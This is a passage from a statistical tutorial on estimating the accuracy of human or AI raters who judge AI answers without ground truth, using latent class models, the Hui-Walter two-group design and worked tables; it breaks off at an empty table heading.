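Knowing only the expert's minimum accuracies still puts bounds on the base rate. Suppose the expert in Table A accepts at least 85% of correct answers and rejects at least 80% of incorrect ones. The expert accepts 75% of all items, so correct answers can make up at most 0.75 / 0.85 = 88% of them. The expert rejects 25%, so incorrect answers can make up at most 0.25 / 0.80 = 31%. The base rate therefore lies between 0.69 and 0.88, whatever the overseer does. With several raters, Chen and colleagues recommend recording which rater gave each judgement instead of only counting votes. In their test on toxic comments, with three language models as raters, this roughly halved the width of the range.

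### Limits when errors are independent

If the expert and overseer err independently and the overseer beats chance, the scores from the usual comparison with expert labels become lower limits. The items that the expert calls correct are a mixture. A share p of them really are correct, and because the errors are independent, the overseer accepts those at a rate equal to its sensitivity. The rest are incorrect, and it accepts those at a rate of one minus its specificity. So

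acceptance rate among the expert's "correct" items = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

An overseer who beats chance accepts incorrect answers less often than correct ones. The overseer's acceptance rate on answers the expert labelled "correct" is therefore below the overseer's sensitivity if some of those answers are actually incorrect. Likewise, the rejection rate on answers the expert labelled "incorrect" is below the overseer's specificity if some of those answers are actually correct.

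For Table A, the overseer's sensitivity is therefore at least 0.78 and its specificity at least 0.54, whatever the expert's accuracy, so its J is at least 0.32. A perfect overseer would also fit the table, so none of these values has an upper limit below one. In the account where both raters err, 96% of the expert's "correct" labels are right, and 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.78.

If the analyst also knows the expert's sensitivity and specificity, only one solution satisfies independence. In Table A, when the expert has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85, the solution is an overseer with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.70. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two correction methods that start from a known reference accuracy.

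| Assumption for Table A | Overseer's sensitivity | Overseer's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at 0.90 / 0.85, any shared errors | 0.69 to 0.83 | 0.275 to 0.825 |
| Same expert, tendency to wrongly agree | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.275 to 0.55 |
| Expert at 0.85–0.95 / 0.80–0.90, any shared errors | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.04 to 1 |
| Independent errors, expert's accuracy unknown | At least 0.78 | At least 0.54 |
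| Independent errors, expert at 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The lower limits fail when the raters share enough errors. The worthless overseer has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.30, both below the supposed minimum. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a medical example with a reference test that misses half of all cases but never gives a false positive. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% against this reference if the two tests' errors are independent. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%, because the reference finds mostly the easy cases and the new test finds nearly all of those too. The new test detects only 64% of the cases that the reference misses.

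In a 1990 analysis included in Obradović's review of the medical literature, Valenstein concluded that highly correlated errors make a test look more accurate than it is, while slightly correlated errors can bias the result in either direction. An analyst who suspects some correlation between the errors therefore shouldn't report 0.78 and 0.54 as cautious estimates.

### Ranking two overseers

In practice, the goal is often to choose between two overseers. If each overseer's errors are independent of the expert's, we can use the labels to choose without knowing how accurate the expert is.

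Write 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The covariance of two raters' judgements is then the share of items both accept minus the product of their acceptance rates, which for Table A is the excess agreement of 0.06 found earlier. The formula for that excess follows from how each rater departs from its own average. Let π be the base rate. On correct answers, the expert's acceptance rate is above its overall average by (1 − π) × J(expert), and on incorrect answers it is below the average by π × J(expert). The overseer's rate moves in the same way with its own J. Under independence, nothing else links the two, so we multiply their deviations and average over correct and incorrect answers:

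covariance = π × (1 − π)² × J(expert) × J(overseer) + (1 − π) × π² × J(expert) × J(overseer)

= J(expert) × J(overseer) × π × (1 − π).

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove this identity and use it to rank whole panels of classifiers. They code judgements as plus and minus one, which makes the covariance four times as large. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, also use how the judgements of three classifiers vary together, which lets them estimate the accuracies themselves but isn't possible with only one expert and one overseer.

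Suppose a second overseer judges the same 1,000 items. It agrees with the expert on 618 acceptances and 148 rejections, and accepts another 102 answers that the expert rejects. Its covariance with the expert is 0.618 − 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.078. Dividing this by the first overseer's covariance, 0.06, cancels the expert's J and the base rate, so the second overseer's J is 1.3 times the first's. The two values could be 0.65 and 0.50, for example, or 0.52 and 0.40. This ratio holds even if the overseers share errors with each other, as two language models well might, because the calculation never compares their verdicts directly.

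An easier way to get the same ratio is to score each overseer against the expert's labels as if they were true and compute J from the scores. J is 0.78 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.32 for the first overseer and 0.824 + 0.592 − 1 = 0.416 for the second. The ratio is still 1.3 because the expert's errors shrink both values by the same factor.

The expert's errors can change how overseers rank on sensitivity or specificity taken separately. An overseer with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.72 is better than the first overseer on both. But its specificity measured against this expert would be only 0.51, compared with the first overseer's 0.54, because it accepts more of the good answers that the expert wrongly rejects. The agreement rate can also misrank overseers on J. An overseer who accepts everything has a J of zero but agrees with the expert on 75% of the items, more than the first overseer's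 72%.

Sampling error is also large. By Parisi and colleagues' formula, the first overseer's covariance of 0.060 has a standard error of about 0.007 with 1,000 items. The difference of 0.018 between the overseers would be about 1.8 standard errors if each judged a separate sample of 1,000, and about 2.3 if both judged the same items and their errors were also independent of each other. These overseers differ substantially in J, by 0.15, so a test with 100 items has little chance of ranking overseers reliably by covariance.

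For items to be comparable, they must have the same base rate, and the expert must be equally accurate on them. Suppose the second overseer had judged the answers of a stronger AI system that is right 95% of the time. The factor π × (1 − π) would fall from 0.16 to 0.0475, and the covariance from 0.078 to 0.023. The second overseer would look much worse than the first, despite being better. Computing J against the expert's labels doesn't fix this, because the factor by which the expert's errors shrink J also changes with the base rate.

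Errors that an overseer shares with the expert are harder to deal with. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (2018) splits the covariance of two classifiers into a between-class part, which comes from both following the truth, and a within-class part, which comes from everything else they have in common. The worthless overseer's covariance with the expert is also 0.06, but all of it is within-class. An overseer that had learned from the expert's past judgements could therefore outrank a more accurate one whose errors are independent of the expert's.

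Parisi and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a "cartel" of raters who follow their own target instead of the truth. With enough raters, the cartel produces a detectable pattern in the covariances between raters. One expert and two overseers have only three such covariances, too few to check for this pattern.

If both overseers judge the same items, they can be ranked by accuracy without assuming independence. Whenever they disagree, one of them is right. The second overseer agrees with the expert on 766 items and the first on 720, a lead of 46. Each wrong expert label on an item where the overseers differ can shift the true lead by two, so the second overseer is more accurate as long as fewer than 23 of those labels are wrong. A second opinion on just the items where they differ would check this directly.

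### Ranking AI models with one judge

The same expert labels can also rank the AI models whose answers the expert judges. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, study language models as judges, but their argument applies equally to a human expert. They assume that the judge does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model's answers. If answers are either correct or incorrect, one such judge is enough to rank the models correctly, given unlimited data.

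To see why, write the share of a model's answers that the judge accepts as

acceptance rate = (1 − judge's specificity) + judge's J × model's accuracy.

The acceptance rate rises linearly with the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model gets a higher rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 accepts 75% of answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and 67.5% from a model that is right 70% of the time. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 7.5 but can't reverse it. Choi and colleagues point out that recovering the models' actual accuracies means inverting this relationship, which requires knowing the judge's accuracy.

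Language models may favour their own answers, so Vossler and colleagues also consider judges that are constant only when they judge other models. Four models, two of which are also judges, are then enough. Both judges rate the other two models, which gives their ratings a common scale. Each judge then places the other judge on that scale, so neither has to rate itself.

With three or more levels, such as "incorrect", "partly correct" and "correct", a constant judge, meaning one with the same error rates for every model, is not always enough to rank models correctly. Suppose the judge gives model A a score of 1 on 40% of its answers, 2 on 20% and 3 on 40%, and gives model B a 1 on 20%, a 2 on 60% and a 3 on 20%. Both average 2.0. If the judge is strict and marks one in five answers that deserve a 3 down to a 2, with no other errors, the true averages are 2.10 for A and 2.05 for B. If it is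 lenient and marks one in five answers that deserve a 1 up to a 2, with no other errors, they are 1.90 for A and 1.95 for B. The same scores can therefore come from two constant, fairly accurate judges that imply opposite rankings.

Vossler and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. With two levels, the judge's typical behaviour on incorrect and on correct answers gives two points on a line, and every model lies between them. Moving the points stretches the scale but keeps the models in order. With three levels, the judge's typical behaviour at each level gives a corner of a triangle, and a model's true mix of scores depends on where it lies relative to all three corners. Many triangles fit the same models, and changing the triangle can change the models' order. Adding judges of unknown accuracy doesn't solve this.

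The theorem rules out ranking some pairs of models, but not all. If one model gets mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, their order is the same under almost any reasonable assumption about the judge. Vossler and colleagues check how stable the rankings are on real benchmarks by varying their prior assumptions about the judges.

The constancy assumption is the weak point even with two levels. Suppose model A is right 80% of the time and model B 75%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If it accepts 15% of A's wrong answers but 45% of B's, because B writes more persuasively, it accepts 75% of A's answers and about 79% of B's, so the worse model ranks higher. Vossler and colleagues show that without constancy, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the judge accepts the better model's correct answers at least as often as the worse model's, and likewise for incorrect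 answers. In an experiment on GPQA, they made judges favour models from their own family by changing 80% of the unfavourable verdicts on those models to "correct". The correlation between the true ranking and one based on average scores fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

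## How do two groups of items identify two raters?

Many pairs of accuracies fit Table A, but a second table can rule out nearly all of them. Hui and Walter's design assumes that the two groups have different base rates, that the raters err independently, and that each rater is equally accurate in both groups. Whether the last assumption holds depends heavily on how the analyst chooses the groups.

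Suppose the expert and overseer behind Table A judge another 1,000 answers, from a weaker AI system that is right 40% of the time. The expert still has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the overseer still has 0.80 and 0.70. Of the 400 correct answers, both accept 288, the expert alone accepts 72, the overseer alone accepts 32, and both reject 8. For the 600 incorrect answers, the counts, in the same order, are 27, 63, 153 and 357.

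**Table B**

| | Overseer: "correct" | Overseer: "incorrect" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: "correct" | 315 | 135 | 450 |
| Expert: "incorrect" | 185 | 365 | 550 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If each rater's accuracy is the same in both tables, an analyst who sees only the totals can reject two of the earlier accounts. If the expert were perfect, the overseer's sensitivity would be 0.78 in Table A but 315 / 450 = 0.70 in Table B, and its specificity would be 0.54 in Table A but 0.66 in Table B. If the overseer were perfect, the expert's sensitivity would be 0.84 in Table A but 0.63 in Table B, and its specificity would be 0.45 in Table A but 0.73 in Table B.

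### Solving the two tables by hand

A rater's acceptance rate is (1 − specificity) + J × base rate. The first term is the same in both groups, so it drops out when the analyst subtracts one group's rate from the other's. Write "gap" for the base rate in A minus the base rate in B. Then

expert: 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 = J(expert) × gap

overseer: 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 = J(overseer) × gap

Multiplying the two lines gives J(expert) × J(overseer) × gap² = 0.06.

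The covariances supply the rest. The covariance is 0.06 in Table A and 0.315 − 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.09 in Table B, and under independence each equals J(expert) × J(overseer) × π × (1 − π), where π is the group's base rate. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two J values, which is 0.06 / gap², gives

πA × (1 − πA) = gap²

πB × (1 − πB) = 1.5 × gap²

The second line minus the first is 0.5 × gap² on the right. On the left it is gap × (πA + πB − 1), so πA + πB = 1 + 0.5 × gap. Since πA − πB is the gap itself, πA = 0.5 + 0.75 × gap. Putting this into the first line gives

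0.25 − 0.5625 × gap² = gap²

so gap² = 0.16, and the gap is 0.40 or −0.40.

With a gap of 0.40, the base rates are 0.80 and 0.40. The expert's J is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the overseer's is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The expert accepts incorrect answers at a rate of 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.15, so its specificity is 0.85 and its sensitivity is 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90. The overseer accepts incorrect answers at a rate of 0.70 − 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.30, so its specificity is 0.70 and its sensitivity is 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80. These are the values used to generate the tables.

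The same steps work for any two tables. If e and o are the differences in the expert's and overseer's acceptance rates, and cA and cB are the covariances, then

D = √((e × o + cB − cA)² + 4 × cA × e × o)

J(expert) = D / o, J(overseer) = D / e, gap = e × o / D

For Tables A and B, D is 0.15. Hui and Walter published an equivalent formula. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (Slote and Lee, 2024) applies it to two machine-learning classifiers instead of two medical tests.

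The formula divides by e and o, so it is undefined if either rater accepts the same share of items in both groups, and unstable if the shares are close. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) confirms by simulation that precision depends on how far apart the base rates are. For Tables A and B, a standard large-sample calculation gives standard errors of about 0.025 for the expert's sensitivity and 0.040 for its specificity, and 0.020 and 0.029 for the overseer's. With 100 items per group instead of 1,000, these errors would be roughly three times as large, from 0.06 to 0.13, making it hard to distinguish this overseer from a much better or worse one.

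### The mirror solution

The other root, a gap of −0.40, gives the mirror solution, in which the raters have the same reversed accuracies as before and the base rates are 0.20 in A and 0.60 in B. This solution reproduces all eight counts exactly, so a second group doesn't rule it out.

Slote and Lee choose the sign of the square root by checking which one gives plausible values. The two mirror-image solutions either both pass or both fail a check that the values lie between zero and one, so the analyst still has to assume that the expert does better than chance.

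### Group membership as a third rater

The two-group design is a special case of the three-rater design. When all 2,000 items are pooled, group membership can be treated as a third rater's labels, with every item in group A labeled "correct" and every item in group B labeled "incorrect". Of the 1,200 correct answers, 800 are in A, so this rater's sensitivity is 0.67. Of the 800 incorrect answers, 600 are in B, so its specificity is 0.75. Its J is 0.42, slightly below the overseer's.

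Requiring the expert to be equally accurate in both groups now means requiring the expert and the imaginary rater to err independently. Once the truth about an item is known, also knowing its group doesn't help predict whether the expert will get it right. The same goes for the overseer.

A random split fails because the imaginary third rater would then be guessing. The grouping can be a weak predictor of correctness if the sample is large enough, but the result will be biased if the grouping's errors are correlated with the expert's or the overseer's.

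### More than two answer options

Raters may have more than two options. They may grade an answer as wrong, partly right or right, for example, or sort items into several categories. The two-group method extends to any number of options, k, with some matrix algebra.

For each group, make a k × k table whose rows are the expert's choices and whose columns are the overseer's, with each cell holding the share of items that received that pair of choices. Call the two tables M1 and M2. Let E be the expert's error matrix, in which each column belongs to one true option and lists how often the expert chooses each option when that one is right. Let O be the same matrix for the overseer, and let P1 and P2 be diagonal matrices that hold the base rates of the k options in each group. If the raters err independently, then

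M1 = E × P1 × transpose(O)

M2 = E × P2 × transpose(O)

Multiplying M1 by the inverse of M2 makes the overseer's matrix cancel:

M1 × inverse(M2) = E × P1 × inverse(P2) × inverse(E)

The middle part, P1 × inverse(P2), is a diagonal matrix of base-rate ratios, one for each option. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretch or shrink factor. The columns of E are therefore the eigenvectors of M1 × inverse(M2), and the base-rate ratios are the eigenvalues. An eigenvector has no fixed length, so the analyst scales each one so that its entries add up to 1.

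With M1 from Table A and M2 from Table B, the product has the rows (2.033, −0.300) and (0.189, 0.300). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1/3, which match the ratios between the two groups' shares of correct answers (0.80 / 0.40) and incorrect answers (0.20 / 0.60). The eigenvector for 2 is (0.9, 0.1), so the expert accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 10%. The eigenvector for 1/3 is (0.15, 0.85), so the expert accepts 15% of incorrect answers and rejects 85%. Transposing both tables and repeating the calculation gives the overseer's matrix.

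M2 must be invertible, so each true option must occur in the second group and produce its own pattern of choices from each rater. The base-rate ratios must also all differ. Suppose the shares of three options are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one group and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the other, so the ratios are 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The first column of E can still be found, but any mixture of the other two columns is also an eigenvector, so the expert's error rates on the second and third options remain unknown.

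This rules out treating the letters A to D of a multiple-choice test as the options, because test writers usually shuffle the answers. Each letter is then right about a quarter of the time in every group, so all the ratios are close to one. For such a test, it is better to ask whether the AI's answer is correct, which reduces the problem to two options. The extension suits categories with a meaning of their own, such as grades of correctness or types of error.

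The eigenvectors also don't show which true option each column belongs to. With four options, there are 24 ways to assign the columns to the true options, and all of them fit equally well. The mirror solution is the two-option case of this ambiguity. If we assume that the expert chooses the right option more often than any single wrong one, the largest entry in each column shows which option that column belongs to.

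This result is consistent with Vossler and colleagues' proof that, with three or more levels, even judges with constant error rates can't always rank AI models correctly. Their proof concerns the overall distribution of scores that each judge gives each model, not the joint table, which records what two judges said about the same answer. If two judges err independently, an analyst can treat two AI models as the two groups and recover everything from the joint table for each model. Vossler and colleagues don't assume that judges err independently, and two language models acting as judges may well not.

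### The original tuberculosis data

In their example, Hui and Walter evaluated a new skin test for tuberculosis, the Tine test, against the standard Mantoux test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Group | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
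| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

The estimated base rate of tuberculosis differed greatly between the groups, at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. (The mirror solution would put it at 97.3% among the schoolchildren and 28.3% among the patients.) The estimates for the two tests were as follows.

| | Misses among the diseased (standard error) | False alarms among the healthy (standard error) |
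|---|---|---|
| Mantoux | 3.4% (0.7) | 0.7% (0.4) |
| Tine | 3.1% (0.6) | 1.6% (0.6) |

As a check, Hui and Walter compared the first column with results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis was proven by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The Mantoux test missed 11 of them (3.0%) and the Tine test missed 12 (3.3%). The agreement is good but covers only the tests' misses, not their false alarms. The 362 patients also come from the same sanatorium study as the second group, so they are not a separate sample of sick people.

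The choice of tests is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter expect independent errors from tests with unrelated bases, and both of these tests look for a hardened swelling on the arm after 48 hours. A patient whose skin reacts weakly might test negative on both. The check suggests that this overlap did little to distort the estimated miss rates here, perhaps because both tests were so accurate that they made few errors.

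Hui and Walter also tried a simpler method, which Greenberg and Jekel had proposed in 1969. It treats the standard test as correct, but measures the other test's false alarms only in the group where disease is rare and its misses only in the group where disease is common. For the Tine test, this gave a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and a miss rate of 3.4%, close to the full model's 1.6% and 3.1%.

In the invented tables, this method estimates the overseer's sensitivity as 0.78, from Table A, and its specificity as 0.66, from Table B. The true values are 0.80 and 0.70. The specificity estimate is much better than the 0.54 from Table A alone, and getting it requires only choosing the right rows. If the weaker AI system were right only 5% of the time, the estimated specificity would be about 0.697. So if the expert's and overseer's errors are independent, an evaluator with a set of mostly wrong answers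 can measure how well the overseer catches wrong answers, with little bias from the expert's mistakes.

A judge and jury who consider the same evidence are a closer parallel to an expert and an overseer. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) describes how Gastwirth and Sinclair applied the design to 411 American trials from the 1950s in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The judge and jury were the raters, and burglary and car theft cases were the two groups. The model estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and judges only 1.2%. It estimated that judges would convict 0.0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was 39.9 percentage points, so that estimate is almost uninformative. Spencer also doubts that the error rates are constant, because some cases are harder and have weaker evidence than others.

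### When counting unknowns misleads

The algebra above was necessary because a model can have as many free numbers as unknowns and still not be identified. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) cites a case from Jones and colleagues with two tests, three groups and errors that the tests may share. That model has nine free numbers and nine unknowns, but it is not identified.

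Every group of items is a mix of correct and incorrect answers, and only the proportions vary. From Table B to Table A, the expert's acceptance rate rises from 0.45 to 0.75, the overseer's from 0.50 to 0.70, and the share both accept from 0.315 to 0.585. If we treat these three shares as coordinates, each table is a point in space, and any other group judged by these raters must lie on the straight line through the two points. Groups can fall only on the part of the line between the point for all-incorrect answers and the point for all-correct answers.

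We can locate those ends because independent raters have zero covariance within a group of only correct or only incorrect answers, so the third share equals the product of the first two. If we continue past Table A by half the distance between the tables, the shares become 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72, and 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If we continue past Table B by the full distance, they become 0.15, 0.30 and 0.045, and 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. These are the only two points on the line with zero covariance, so they must be the two ends. Choosing which end is "correct" means choosing between the solution and its mirror.

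If the raters may share errors, the ends can lie elsewhere on the line, and a third group doesn't help to find them. Its table has three numbers, but the table has to lie on the same line, so the only new information is its position there. That position shows only where the third group's base rate falls relative to the others. Each further group also adds one unknown and one useful number, so the model, which has eight unknowns and six numbers for two groups, stays two numbers short however many groups the analyst adds. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* reaches the same conclusion, and finds that adding more tests does not solve the problem either if their errors may be related without restriction.

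*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* evaluates two COVID-19 tests in three groups of people and describes the model with independent errors as fully identifiable because there are nine free numbers and only seven unknowns. The conclusion is right if the tests are informative and the base rates differ, but the count alone does not prove it. Adding one term for shared errors among the infected and another among the uninfected, as the study's formulas do, brings the unknowns to nine. The count still balances, but Jones and colleagues showed that identification fails in this case. The two spare numbers in the independent-error model also cannot test independence, because they only check whether the third table lies on the line, which it will if accuracy is constant, whether or not the raters share errors.

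A model is locally identified if no other values close to the true ones fit the data, and globally identified if no other values fit at all. Goodman's method, which Jones and colleagues developed further, examines how the predicted shares respond to small changes in the unknowns. If some combination of small changes leaves every share unchanged, the model may have a continuous range of solutions. This check cannot detect a distant second solution, such as the mirror one. Duan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Global identifiability of latent class models*, instead use Gröbner bases, a technique from algebra that rewrites a system of polynomial equations so that all of its solutions can be found. For two raters and two groups, the hand calculation also finds every solution, because it ends in one quadratic equation with exactly two roots.

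Other assumptions can take the place of a second rater. In the 2021 paper, Duan and colleagues consider a single imperfect label per case and assume that the base rate follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as some known feature of the case changes. One feature is then enough to identify all the model's parameters, provided that the label is better than chance and the feature takes at least four different values and affects the base rate. In principle, an analyst could estimate an expert's accuracy from one label per item and a feature such as the length of each question. But all the information about the expert's errors would come from the exact shape of the curve, so the estimate would depend heavily on an assumption that people usually make for convenience.

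### What shared errors do to the estimates

Suppose the expert and overseer keep their true accuracies, but their judgments have a covariance of 0.02 among the correct answers and 0.02 among the incorrect ones. This raises the overall covariance in each group by 0.02. Table A becomes 605, 145, 95 and 155, and Table B becomes 335, 115, 165 and 385. The row and column totals don't change.

This modest dependence raises the share of correct answers that both raters get wrong from 2%, the rate if their errors were independent, to 4%. Differences in difficulty alone could cause it. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* shows that when a hidden feature splits cases into two kinds, the covariance depends on the product of the two tests' changes in accuracy between the two kinds. Suppose half of the correct answers are easy and both raters accept all of them, while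 on the hard half the expert accepts 80% and the overseer 60%. The averages are still 0.90 and 0.80, and the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.02, even though the raters never influence each other.

Applying the two-group formula to the new tables gives a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.89 for the expert, and 0.83 and 0.73 for the overseer. These estimates are too high because the model treats the raters' agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. It therefore places the two ends of the line in the previous section too far out.

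| Covariance in each truth class | Expert's estimated sensitivity / specificity | Overseer's estimated sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| 0 (true values) | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.76 |
| 0.08 | 1.04 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.79 |

The error goes in the opposite direction if the raters tend to make different mistakes, for example because they know different subjects. In the last row, the expert's estimated sensitivity is above one, which would alert the analyst because it is impossible. The rows above it contain no impossible estimates, so the analyst would have no such warning. Slote and Lee suggest checking for independence with a goodness-of-fit test on the table of counts, but this can't detect shared errors here. The two-group model has as many parameters as there are free counts,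 so it fits the tables with shared errors as exactly as it fits the originals.

With 1,000 items per group, a covariance of 0.02 distorts the estimates by roughly one to one and a half standard errors. More data would shrink the standard errors but not the distortion. Even so, the two-group method estimates the overseer's specificity at 0.73, which is closer to the true 0.70 than the 0.62 we get by scoring the overseer against the expert in the new Table A.

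Comparisons with known answers suggest that the distortion can be far worse than in this example. Spencer describes a survey that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades in three differently worded questions, which researchers could check against the registrar's records. On each of two questions, about a quarter of the graduates who had received a D or F did not report it. A latent class model that treated the three answers as independent estimated that only 1% to 2% did not. Presumably, people who had forgotten or wanted to hide a bad grade denied it each time, and this consistency made the model's error estimates too low. In another example from Spencer, three hearing tests gave false alarms for 36% to 54% of people with normal hearing, but the model estimated 13% to 31%.

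Spencer's explanation is that a latent class model divides the items in whatever way best accounts for the judgements, which may not separate true from false. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, he shows that under fairly general conditions the error rates it estimates are no higher than the real ones. If an expert and an overseer both respond to how well argued an answer is, the model's estimate of their accuracy may instead measure how reliably they detect a good argument.

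*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) recommends allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure that there are any, because it found that doing so reduces precision only slightly. With two raters and two groups, allowing for shared errors would add two unknowns to a model that already has as many as the data can estimate. The analyst would therefore need prior knowledge or more raters.

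Some conclusions hold even if the raters share errors. The acceptance rates in the two groups don't depend on how the raters' errors are related, so the ratio of the expert's J to the overseer's is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 in every row of the table above. The expert's J can't exceed one, so the overseer's can't exceed 0.67. The two groups' base rates can't differ by more than one, so if the expert beats chance, the overseer's J is at least 0.20. That excludes the worthless overseer from the earlier account of Table A, who would have accepted 70% of the answers in Table B instead of 50%.

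## Which groups of items can an oversight dataset use?

In principle, an analyst can group items by subject, by difficulty, or by which AI wrote the answer. AI answers must be correct much more often in one group than in the other, and each rater's accuracy must be the same in both. These requirements tend to conflict, because whatever makes an AI answer more questions correctly often changes how hard its answers are to judge.

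This conflict arose in a study of livestock in Senegal. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, Calvo-Urbano, Léger and colleagues (2023) tested 195 cattle, sheep and goats for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. They compared a urine test designed for people with a combination of three other tests. The animals could be divided in three ways.

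| Split | Infection rates | Urine test's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Slaughtered and live animals | Too similar to use | Similar |
| Sheep and goats in Barkedji and in Richard Toll | 26% and 16% | 49% and 12% |
| Cattle and sheep or goats, both in Barkedji | 81% and 26% | 81% and 49% |

The infection percentages come from an earlier survey of slaughtered animals in the same areas. The researchers had planned to use slaughtered and live animals as their two groups, but merged them because their infection rates were too similar. Cattle and small animals had very different infection rates, but the test also worked much better in cattle. The samples were small, and the 49% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 87%, so the differences in sensitivity are uncertain. Still, no split clearly produced groups that differed in infection rate and in which the test worked equally well.

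### How far apart must the base rates be?

The overseer's acceptance rate changes by 0.20 between Tables A and B, which is its J of 0.50 times the 0.40 gap in base rates. With 200 items per group, the standard error of that change is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200), or about 0.048. The change is about four times its standard error, which is large enough to use.

If the gap were only 0.10, the change would be 0.05, about equal to its standard error. In many samples the change would be close to zero or negative. The two-group formula divides by this change, so the estimates could take almost any value. The table keeps the first group's base rate at 0.80, as in Table A, and raises the second group's. Its last two columns come from the same large-sample calculation as the standard errors for Tables A and B.

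| Base rates | Change in overseer's acceptance rate | Standard error of overseer's specificity, 200 items per group | Same, 1,000 items per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Halving the gap roughly doubles the standard error, so keeping the same precision takes about four times as many items. With 200 items per group and a gap of 0.10, the estimate for an overseer with a true specificity of 0.70 could easily be 0.40 or 0.95.

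*On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) reports the same pattern for the estimated base rate. Its example has 2,000 people in two equal groups, an overall base rate of 0.30, and two fairly good tests. When the groups' base rates differed by 0.10, the typical error in the estimated overall rate was about 0.12, roughly double the error when they differed by 0.20. An estimate of 0.30 that is typically wrong by 0.12 isn't much use, even though the model is identified and all its assumptions hold.

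Gustafson also compared the effects of a small gap and dependent errors. He kept the gap at 0.20 and raised the correlation between the tests' errors from zero to 0.5, while still analysing the data as if the errors were independent. This tended to increase the estimates' error less than shrinking the gap towards zero did. The pattern looked the same with a second set of test accuracies. But the comparison depends on the sample size. With 100 times as many people, the sampling error from a small gap would shrink to about a tenth, while the bias from dependent errors would stay the same. Oversight datasets usually have hundreds of items, or a few thousand, so a small gap is at least as serious a problem as dependent errors.

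Standard errors can also be misleading when the gap is small. Gustafson simulated 200 datasets of 2,000 people with a gap of 0.07 and analysed them with a uniform prior. In the scenario with a true base rate of 0.15, the estimates were too high by 0.12 on average, and the 80% intervals contained the true value only 23% of the time. Even 2,000 people were too few for the large-sample theory behind such intervals to be accurate.

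Real groups can differ by this little. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) divided 3,317 people in São Tomé and Príncipe into four groups by age and fever. The researchers estimated that 3.2% of older people without a fever had malaria, compared with about 10.3% in the other three groups. A doctor would expect these groups to differ, but the largest gap between them was about 0.07. The researchers had three tests for each person, so they didn't need the gap to identify the model.

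An evaluator can check the gap in base rates between the two groups before collecting any overseer verdicts. J can't exceed one, so if the expert is equally accurate in both groups, the base rates differ by at least as much as the expert's acceptance rates, apart from sampling error. For Tables A and B, that minimum is 0.30. If the expert's acceptance rates differ by only a few percentage points, the evaluator should look for other groups.

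### What happens if accuracy changes between groups?

Suppose the overseer judges the weaker AI system's answers less accurately than the stronger system's, with a sensitivity of 0.70 instead of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.60 instead of 0.70. The expert's accuracy is unchanged. Of the 400 correct answers in the second group, both raters accept 252, the expert alone accepts 108, the overseer alone accepts 28, and both reject 12. For the 600 incorrect answers, the counts in the same order are 36, 54, 204 and 306. Table C replaces Table B.

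**Table C**

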